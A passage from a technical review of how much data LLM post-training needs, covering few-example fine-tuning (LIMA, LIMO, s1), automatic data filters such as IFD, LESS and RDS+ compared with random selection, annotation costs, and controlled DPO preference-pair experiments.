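| Event supplied in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning on the events raised every score, so a model can learn facts after pretraining. The direct scores in that row mostly measure memory, because the direct questions were the training prompts. The multihop questions were new to the model, so its improvement on them shows that it could use some of what it had learned.

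This result contradicts a strict version of the hypothesis more than the original one. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim that a model learns its knowledge entirely during pretraining, whereas Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely". Prior training on reasoning helped regardless of how the model received the facts, and the best multihop score, 71, came from putting the event in the prompt. For a team whose subject changes often, this suggests using demonstrations to teach the model how to use information, and supplying the information itself with each question.

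### Mixing two small datasets

*LIMIT* had found a similar difference between judge and benchmark results a year earlier. Researchers at Princeton and MosaicML trained the base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA's examples, on general instruction datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, and on small random samples of those datasets. They scored the models on 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and had GPT-4 compare the responses the models gave to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

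Training on LIMA's data improved the benchmark scores of both base models, but less than training on the instruction datasets did. However, GPT-4 chose the LIMA-trained 30B model over the one trained on 56,200 instruction examples in 60.7% of comparisons, and over the one trained on a random 1,000 of those examples in 79.5%. The LIMA-trained models tended to write longer responses with bullet points, and the researchers did not check how much length alone explained GPT-4's choices.

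On the benchmarks, a random 1,000 examples worked as well as all 56,200 for the 30B model, and 5,000 worked as well as 59,300 for the 7B model. When the researchers added LIMA's examples to these samples, both models still scored close to those trained on the full instruction datasets. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained on the mixture to the one trained on LIMA's data alone in 65.1% of comparisons. In the same comparison at 30B, the mixture of only 2,000 examples lost slightly, with 46.7%, but did much better than the instruction sample without LIMA's examples, which got 20.5%. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences may be noise.

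With more training examples, benchmark scores plateau in *LIMIT* but rise steadily on GSM8K, and differences between the tests probably explain most of this contrast. Many of *LIMIT*'s benchmarks require only a single word or a choice among options, so a model that already knows the answer only has to learn how to give it. A GSM8K problem takes several steps, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

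### Reasoning from about a thousand examples

Two papers in early 2025 reported that a model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems from few training examples. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on problems paired with reasoning traces, which are long written solutions that show the solver trying ideas, checking them and backtracking.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 training examples. Its main test was the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, and it also used nine other benchmarks.

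| Data added to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| 100,000 examples from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO's 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

The NuminaMath comparison exaggerates the effect of using less data, because NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step answers without the long self-checking traces. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison, since its traces come from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. But it also covers programming, science and puzzles, so much of its data had little relevance to the mostly mathematical tests.

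In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and trained a model on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with "budget forcing", which appends "Wait" to keep the model from ending its reasoning too early. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, but led the s1 model by only one to three points on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

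The paper's evidence that 1,000 chosen examples work as well as the whole pool of 59,000 is weak. Without the "Wait" trick, the model trained on the full pool scored 53.3% on the AIME and the model trained on the chosen 1,000 scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the full pool's advantage runs from −13 to +20 points, so the test could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, four problems fewer than the chosen set. The untrained model's score is also uncertain, since the two papers report 16.5% and 26.7% for the same model on the same 30 problems.

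Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of their training solutions correct, which supports this view because the examples must have taught a way of working more than right answers. Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included better mathematical data.

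*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and interprets the 1,000-example result as showing that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. However, both teams started from a model that its developers had already post-trained, and neither ran the experiment on the underlying base model. The results therefore show that a small number of examples can redirect a capable assistant, but they don't establish how much of the reasoning ability came from pretraining alone.

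The totals of 817 and 1,000 examples also leave out much of the work. To get its 817 problems, the LIMO team ran models on a pool of tens of millions and discarded those the models solved too easily. Its researchers then studied the remaining solutions together to decide what made a good one. People wrote none of the traces in *s1*.

### Larger reasoning datasets

Later experiments tested whether a thousand examples are enough. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the LIMO and s1 datasets and on random samples of their own data, which covers many subjects. All the traces came from DeepSeek-R1. The s1 team had switched from Gemini to DeepSeek-R1 for a second version of its data, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

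| Training data | Examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.0% | 49.1% | 47.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | 34.0% | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 36.9% | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% | 57.8% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 61.9% |

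Training on 1,000 random examples gave higher scores than training on LIMO's hand-picked set on all three tests, and roughly the same scores as training on s1's set. This weakens the case for careful selection, at least for a small model and for tests that go beyond mathematics. The first 1,000 random examples still added 8 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 11 for the next 499,000. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 added 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 2 on MATH-500.

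Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, likewise found that scores rose as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher when trained on samples from it than when trained on LIMO or the second version of s1. But only part of their progress came from dataset size. On the 2025 AIME, their successive 7B models scored 25.3% after training on 114,000 examples, 38.7% on about a million and 53.3% on 1.2 million. The last step added only a fifth more data, but it also used better-chosen questions and a different teacher model.

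Matching the training data to the test could also matter more than a fiftyfold difference in quantity. Li and colleagues evaluated a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 10,000 examples from the final OpenThoughts dataset, which is mostly mathematics. It scored 72.3% on MATH-500, the same as a model trained on 500,000 random examples from *NaturalThoughts*. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.9%, while the *NaturalThoughts* model scored 48.3%.

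A teacher model writes the traces, so a team that can use one can generate 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 without needing more annotators, and pay mainly for computing. The case for a very small dataset is stronger when no model can yet provide good demonstrations and experts have to write them.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

The experiments so far disagree partly because the superficial alignment hypothesis never specified how much training counts as little, or how good the result has to be. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of information. They define the complexity of a task at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

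C(T_δ) = min { length(program) : score(program) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school maths from scratch would presumably be very long. It may be very short if it can use a pretrained model's weights and they don't count towards its length. The restated hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many complex tasks if it has access to a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built programs in three ways and measured them:

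- A prompt program contains a compressed set of instructions or worked examples, which it places before each question.
- A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights, already trained, which it attaches to the model.

The base model Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photograph. Much longer programs did not substantially improve on that score. The pattern was the same in translation, where a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

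Post-training made the programs much shorter. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score, and the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained versions, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Developers had included GSM8K training material in both models' post-training, which may account for some of the improvement. A user's short program also relies on the 150 to 180 gigabytes of data that developers had already used for post-training.

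All these lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. The method can therefore show that little information is enough, but never that a lot is necessary. The restated hypothesis is also still imprecise, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. They report the whole trade-off between length and score, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer but makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

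### How both findings can be true

The claims that little information is needed and that more examples keep helping are compatible because they concern different quantities. The length of a program measures how much must be added to the model once the solution is known. Finding that solution takes evidence, and the number of examples measures how much of it training needs. Similarly, a safe's combination may be only six digits long, but someone who doesn't know it could need hundreds of thousands of attempts.

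The measured length of an adapter program covers the finished adapter and a short script, but not the data used to produce the adapter. For maths, the researchers trained every adapter on 395,000 examples. A small adapter is therefore no evidence that a small dataset would have produced it.

The two findings also refer to different target scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, in reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, that a model can reach a good score with very little information and still need far more to reach its best score. On GSM8K, gaining six more points took about 275 times as much information, 151 kilobytes instead of 545 bytes. The gains level off much as they do in the data curves.

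The unit used to measure dataset size matters most for a team on a small budget, because the team pays per example rather than per byte. For Llama-3-8B, going from 1,000 maths demonstrations to all 7,500 adds about 14 points on the fitted curve. The 6,500 extra demonstrations would take up a few megabytes of text but would cost $32,500 at $5 each.

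## Tests of automatic data filters against random selection

Writing thousands of new demonstrations is expensive, but public datasets already contain millions. LIMA selected examples by hand, and automatic filters try to do the same by calculation. Developers of filters often report that a model trained on the best-scoring 5% or 10% of a large pool matches or beats one trained on all of it. A harder test is to compare the filter with a random selection of the same size, since random selection requires no scoring.

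Filtering a pool that already has responses saves training compute but not annotation, because even the responses the filter discards have already been written or generated. The compute saved is worth little to a small team. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, put the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on all 15,000 human-written examples in Dolly at $5.20. At the $5 per demonstration estimated earlier, writing those examples would cost about $75,000. A small team's main reason to filter is therefore to get a better model.

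### How the filters score an example

The most direct approach is to have a judge model grade each example. AlpaGasus (2023) used GPT-3.5 to grade each example in the Alpaca dataset from 1 to 5 and kept those with the highest grades. DEITA (2023) trained its own scoring model to make grading cheaper. To avoid near-duplicates, it also compared each candidate with the examples already chosen.

Perplexity filters use a language model's own predictions instead of a grade. For a question Q and a response A of N tokens, the average loss is

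L(A|Q) = −(1/N) Σ log P(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is e^L. Some filters keep the examples with the highest perplexity, on the theory that a model learns most from what it finds difficult. Others keep the middle of the range.

A high loss may only mean that the response contains unusual words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, corrected for this with the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score, which divides the loss by L(A), the loss on the same response when the model has not seen the question:

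IFD(Q, A) = L(A|Q) / L(A)

Suppose the model's loss on a response is 2.0 without the question. If the loss falls to 1.0 with the question, the IFD is 0.5, and the model already uses the question well. If it falls only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9, and the model should have more to learn from the example. A score above 1 means that the question made the response harder to predict, so the filter discards the example because the two probably don't match. The researchers sorted the questions into 100 clusters, trained the model briefly on ten examples from each, and then used it to score the whole pool. They kept the examples with the highest scores below 1.

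LESS and RDS+ select data for a particular task, so they need a few examples of it. LESS, from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimates how much training on a candidate z would help with a target example z′. One small step of training on z changes the loss on z′ by about

−η ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. The method has four steps:

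1. Train a small set of added weights on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a copy of the model after each.
2. For each copy, calculate the update that every candidate would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compress the gradients of the target examples in the same way, and score each candidate by how closely its update matches them.
4. Train the final model on the candidates with the highest scores.

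The score adds up the matches over the saved copies θᵢ, weighted by the learning rate ηᵢ at each stage:

score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ) )

Here Γ is the update made by Adam, the usual training algorithm. The cosine measures only direction. Without it, short responses would dominate the selection, because they tend to produce larger gradients.

RDS+ compares texts rather than updates. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, feed each example to a language model and average its internal states hᵢ from the last layer into a single vector:

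e = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

L is now the number of tokens in the example. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so their states reflect more of the text. The score is the cosine similarity between a candidate's vector and a target example's. A round-robin procedure then adds the most similar unused candidate for each target example in turn until the subset is full.

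### How well the filters carried over

IFD did well in its first tests. Three people compared a model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD scores against one trained on all 52,000 examples. The model trained on the 5% won on 49 of 100 prompts, tied on 25 and lost on 26. Models trained on random subsets did worse than the model trained on the full dataset. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the IFD-selected 5% produced a model with 36.5% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the model trained on everything.

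Diddee and Ippolito tested whether such gains hold elsewhere. They applied AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and a rule that keeps the longest responses to four datasets, choosing 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples each time. They trained LLaMA-7B on each subset and compared it with models trained on three random subsets of the same size.

On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to open-ended prompts, only DEITA beat random selection in every setting, and its lead was smaller at 10,000 examples than at 5,000. On Dolly, IFD was the best filter at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a team that chose its filter in a 5,000-example trial would have picked the wrong one for the larger set.

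Results also varied by benchmark. Filters that did well on AlpacaEval did not reliably do well on IFEval's checkable instructions. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated at the smallest budget and uncorrelated at the largest. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged over more tests of knowledge and reasoning. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every subset, filtered or random.

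However, the filters did identify useful examples. When the researchers drew random samples only from examples that no filter had chosen, these samples did worse than all the other selections in most tests. An ordinary random sample includes some of the examples the filters chose, which may be enough for it to do well.

The same study calculated the cost of the filters from GPT-3.5 fees and the rent for a machine with eight graphics processors. These costs exclude training on the chosen subset.

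| Dataset | Examples | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Evol-Instruct | about 200,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

Running IFD cost two to seven times as much as the training it was supposed to save. DEITA cost about twice as much as full training on the three smaller datasets, and only AlpaGasus was always cheaper than training. These sums are still small compared with annotation, since even $427 would pay for only about 85 written demonstrations. Most of these filters did not reliably improve the model, though one that did would be worth the money.

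### Choosing 10,000 examples from millions

Ivison and colleagues tested the filters on a much larger pool of 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tülu 2, an openly documented assistant. They also drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from it. For each of seven benchmarks, the filters selected 10,000 examples, and the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on them. Their stronger random baseline, called "balanced", drew equally from each source dataset so that the largest ones did not dominate.

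In each cell of the table, the first score is for the pool of 200,000 and the second for the pool of 5.8 million.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 33.2 / 29.0 | 80.6 / 78.0 | 42.2 / 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.3 / 2.5 | 77.6 / 74.4 | 34.2 / 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 12.9 / 12.5 | 81.6 / 82.3 | 39.4 / 38.9 |
| IFD | 45.9 / 44.6 | 57.9 / 46.6 | 38.7 / 35.8 |
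| LESS | 37.9 / not run | 84.7 / not run | 44.2 / not run |
| RDS+ | 42.3 / 53.5 | 88.2 / 88.5 | 46.4 / 50.5 |

A larger pool should help a good filter because it contains more excellent examples, but it also contains more examples that get high scores for the wrong reasons. RDS+ gained four points from the larger pool, while IFD and both perplexity filters did worse. Running LESS on 5.8 million examples would have exceeded the researchers' computing budget.

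RDS+ and LESS had an advantage because they used examples of each benchmark's task and chose a different training set for each, while IFD and perplexity each produced one ranking for all seven benchmarks. The results therefore reflect the value of knowing the task as much as the quality of the scoring. The random scores are averages of three runs, but each filter's score comes from a single run, so a gap of a point or two could be noise. The 9.4-point lead of RDS+ over random selection from the large pool is too wide to be noise.

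IFD's results depended heavily on the benchmark. With the small pool, it beat balanced random selection by 12.7 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 22.7 on SQuAD, where the model has to find a short answer in a passage. When the filters selected one general training set of 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, ahead of the hand-assembled Tülu 2 mixture at 54.4. On SQuAD, it scored only 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection.

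The likely cause is the data IFD chose. Ivison and colleagues found that it strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and training on such conversations raises AlpacaEval scores. SQuAD scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, so a chatty response loses points even when it is correct. Some of IFD's loss there may therefore come from longer answers rather than worse reading comprehension. A team that tested only on AlpacaEval would have considered IFD an excellent filter.

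RDS+ also had the best average for the general training set, at 50.9, against 49.5 for Tülu 2's own mixture and 47.5 for balanced random selection. Its lead over balanced random selection was smaller with the newer Llama-3.1-8B and a pool built from Tülu 3's data, at 76.1 to 74.7.

Scoring a pool takes far more compute than training on a small subset of it. By the paper's estimates, scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes about 190 times as much compute as training on the 10,000 it selects. That is a third of the compute needed to train on the whole pool, whereas LESS would need one and a half times as much as training on the whole pool. With scoring included, RDS+ used compute better than random selection only for subsets of roughly 326,000 examples or more. The extra compute may not matter to a team with few labels and spare processors, and a smaller model can do the scoring with little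 loss of quality.

### Comparisons from late 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support selecting data for a known task, but their results differ on which method is best. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared LESS, RDS+ and a standard text-similarity model at 500 to 10,000 examples, using the same round-robin procedure for all three. With Llama-2-7B and a pool from Tülu 2, LESS did best on three of five benchmarks and RDS+ did best on grade-school maths. With the newer Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ and the text-similarity model matched or beat LESS on maths, coding and reasoning.

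Random selection often did worse than the filters at the smallest budgets but was competitive with them at the largest. On some tests, fine-tuning did not help. For example, the Qwen3-4B base model scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without fine-tuning than after training on any of the subsets. The model may have already learned most of what the pool covered, or its pretraining data may have included the test.

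Nayak and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much the best-matched subset can gain over a random one. The limit contains a term proportional to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions used to represent them. This term shrinks as the budget grows, as the gain did in the experiments, but it explains little of how quickly the gain shrank. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, ten times as many examples would reduce the term by only about 0.03%. The term would shrink faster if the data vary along far fewer dimensions, which they may. The proof also assumes that the training loss has a simple bowl shape, which is not true of large neural networks.

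*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) strengthens the case against choosing examples for their difficulty. The researchers compared random selection with selection by perplexity and four other difficulty scores on three question-answering datasets, and random selection often did as well or better. They suggest that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the pool. They sorted each pool into clusters and compared how a subset and the full pool were spread across them. Models trained on subsets that differed more from the pool tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The researchers leave open whether the narrowness causes the lower accuracy.

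They then built a selection method that sorts the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to choose and takes one example at random from each, without using a difficulty score. The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B trained on subsets of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3's data.

| Method | Examples | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 500 | 61.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
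| Random | 500 | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| One per cluster | 500 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 2,500 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 30.3 |
| Random | 2,500 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| One per cluster | 2,500 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 12,500 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| Random | 12,500 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 12,500 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| Full sample | 50,000 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

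Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity performed very poorly on reasoning and coding at 500 examples. Pandia and colleagues conclude that their cluster method is consistently the best on this data, but it usually beat random selection by only about a point, and it scored almost five points lower on coding at 2,500 examples. On coding, every subset scored well below the full sample, which is a good reason not to filter if a team already has the responses and can afford to train on all of them.

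New filters still beat random selection in the papers that introduce them. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on a random 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than a model trained on the full dataset, while the paper's own filter improved on the full-data result. But the base model was LLaMA-7B, so the experiment repeats the setting in which IFD first looked good. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) uses newer models and three data pools. With 10,000 examples, its filter beat the best competing method by 1% to 3% of the average score, or about one or two points on a score of 60.

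The choice of measure still affects the ranking. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that IFD beat DEITA on a later version of AlpacaEval but lost to it on BBH. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports an advantage over random selection at 8,192 examples, but it measures this by loss on test responses, and lower loss does not guarantee better answers. When Nayak and colleagues trained on the 500 examples that each method rated closest to the task, the text-similarity model's selection led to better scores than LESS's on four of five benchmarks, despite a much higher loss.

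Developers of reasoning models often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which can erase a filter's early advantage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training on the shortest examples improved scores faster than training on random ones, but high scores after SFT did not reliably predict the results after reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), diverse examples led to better results after reinforcement learning than random ones, though with only one training run for each.

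### When filtering saves annotation

Filtering can reduce the number of demonstrations a team has to write if suitable ones already exist in a public pool. The team then pays only for the target examples that tell RDS+ or LESS what to look for. These need both a prompt and a good response, and they should resemble the requests the model will receive. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 and 500 per benchmark:

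| Benchmark | Target examples | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 8 | $40 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 9 | $45 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 16 | $80 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 50 | $250 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 81 | $405 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 285 | $1,425 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 500 | $2,500 |

Given eight maths examples, RDS+ selected 10,000 training examples from the large pool. Llama-2-7B scored 33.9% on GSM8K after training on them, compared with 16.5% after training on a balanced random selection. Selecting data this way works only if the pool contains relevant material. A hospital that needs answers in its own format, or a team working in a language with little public data, may find nothing similar enough.

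Poorly matched target examples can also make selection worse than random. Ivison and colleagues used difficult chat prompts from another benchmark, Arena Hard, as the targets for a general training set. With Llama-2-7B, this worked almost as well as using examples from the seven benchmarks, with an average of 50.4 against 50.9. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Tülu 3 pool, the average was 67.3, more than seven points below balanced random selection.

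If no suitable responses exist, a team can still save on annotation by filtering prompts before anyone answers them. Companies often have thousands of logged user requests but only enough money to answer a few hundred. Most of the filters can't be used at this stage, because IFD, LESS and judge grades all need a response to score. Filtering after the responses have been written raises the cost of each one the team keeps. If a team pays $5 each for 10,000 demonstrations and keeps 1,000, each one it keeps has cost $50.

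Similarity and clustering methods can work with prompts alone, but the evidence for them is weak. When Ivison and colleagues restricted RDS+ to the prompts, its average from the small pool fell from 46.4 to 43.2, only a point above balanced random selection. Comparing only the responses gave 45.1, so much of the useful information was in the responses, which a team would not yet have paid for. In *From Quantity to Quality*, sampling from clusters of Alpaca examples did about as well as random selection. Both experiments used datasets with existing responses and measured the model's score, not how many fewer responses a team would need to buy. A team with a large set of logged requests can remove duplicates and sample across topics at almost no cost, but this is unlikely to reduce its annotation bill by much.

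## Controlled experiments on what makes a preference pair useful

A demonstration is useful if its response is worth copying. A preference pair contains two responses, so its value could come from the quality of the preferred response, the quality gap between the two, or the pair's difficulty, meaning how hard it is for the model to rank them in the labelled order. A team with a small budget needs to know which of these properties matters most, because increasing each one costs a different amount. Researchers have compared them by building DPO datasets that differ mainly in one property. Models supplied nearly all the labels and quality scores in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about human judgement.

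### The model that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimize the DPO loss exactly. For a prompt x, let π_w(y|x) be the probability that a preferred response is y, and π_l(y|x) the probability that a rejected response is y. If each pair combines independent draws from these two distributions, the best model is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, written π₀ in the DPO loss, and β is the same constant as in that loss. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula holds even if the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

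Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good one, a middling one and a poor one. The reference model gives the good response half the time, which is more often than it appears in the training data. With made-up probabilities and β set to 1, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, π_ref | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Preferred responses, π_w | 30% | 40% | 30% |
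| Rejected responses, π_l | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Ratio π_w / π_l | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ratio × π_ref | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Model after DPO | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The trained model gives the good response 62.5% of the time, although only 30% of the preferred responses were good. SFT on the same preferred responses would have pulled the model down towards 30%. A smaller β makes the effect larger, because it raises the ratio to a higher power. At the common setting of 0.1, the formula gives the good response a probability of 98.9%. Real training stops long before the model reaches that probability, usually after one or two passes through the data.

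Changing either side of the pair can improve the result. If the preferred responses were 60% good, 30% middling and 10% poor, the final share of good responses would be 84.5%. If instead the rejected responses were 10% good, 40% middling and 50% poor, the final share would be 78%. The formula therefore does not determine which side matters more. Pan and colleagues argue that the preferred side usually does, because two sets of rejected responses can produce similar models even when they differ greatly in kinds of text that almost never appear among the preferred responses.

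### Fixing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, and used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into tiers from best to worst. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the preferred one.

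The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects statistically for the judge's bias towards longer answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Tier of the response that varied | Preferred fixed at best, rejected varied | Rejected fixed at worst, preferred varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
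| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, compared with at most 2.9 for changing the rejected response. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, the ranges were 5.7 and 1.7 points. But improving the preferred response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so the last column mixes the effect of a better preferred response with that of a wider gap.

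A second experiment separated the effect of the gap in reward score from that of the preferred response's quality. With identical preferred responses, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Better preferred responses had a much larger effect. With the gap at about 3.5, raising their average score from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. The advantage was less clear in grade-school maths, where better preferred responses added 0.7 points in one comparison and 2.8 in the other.

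The rejected responses may have contributed very little here. The model reached 35.8% with SFT on the best responses alone and 36.5% with DPO on the best and worst responses.

### Pairs from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

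The simplest demonstration used bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The experiment supports the hypothesis but also shows a risk, since the model learned to add headings but not when to stop.

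The same idea provides a way to make preference pairs without any annotation:

1. Take a collection of prompts, in this case the 271,000 behind Tülu 3's preference data.
2. Have a small model answer each one, and label its answer as preferred.
3. Have an even smaller model from the same family answer the same prompt, and label its answer as rejected.
4. Train the target model on these pairs with DPO.

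Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on two kinds of preference data and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. In the first kind, the label depends only on which response came from the larger model, so nobody reads the responses. The second kind was the original Tülu 3 data, which came from much stronger models and cost about $10,000 to score with GPT-4o.

| Preference data | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO | Model that wrote the preferred responses |
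|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | several strong models |

The best annotation-free dataset beat the Tülu 3 data by 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie, but an impressive one given the difference in cost. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the size-based labels, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

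However, Qwen 2.5 3B was already ahead of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on MATH (63.1 to 31.2) and AlpacaEval 2 (17.8 to 12.2) before any of this training, so some of the improvement on these tests could have come from a model that was better at them. The other two rows are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was more than 11 points worse than the model it helped to improve, and Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse on grade-school maths, where its pairs raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

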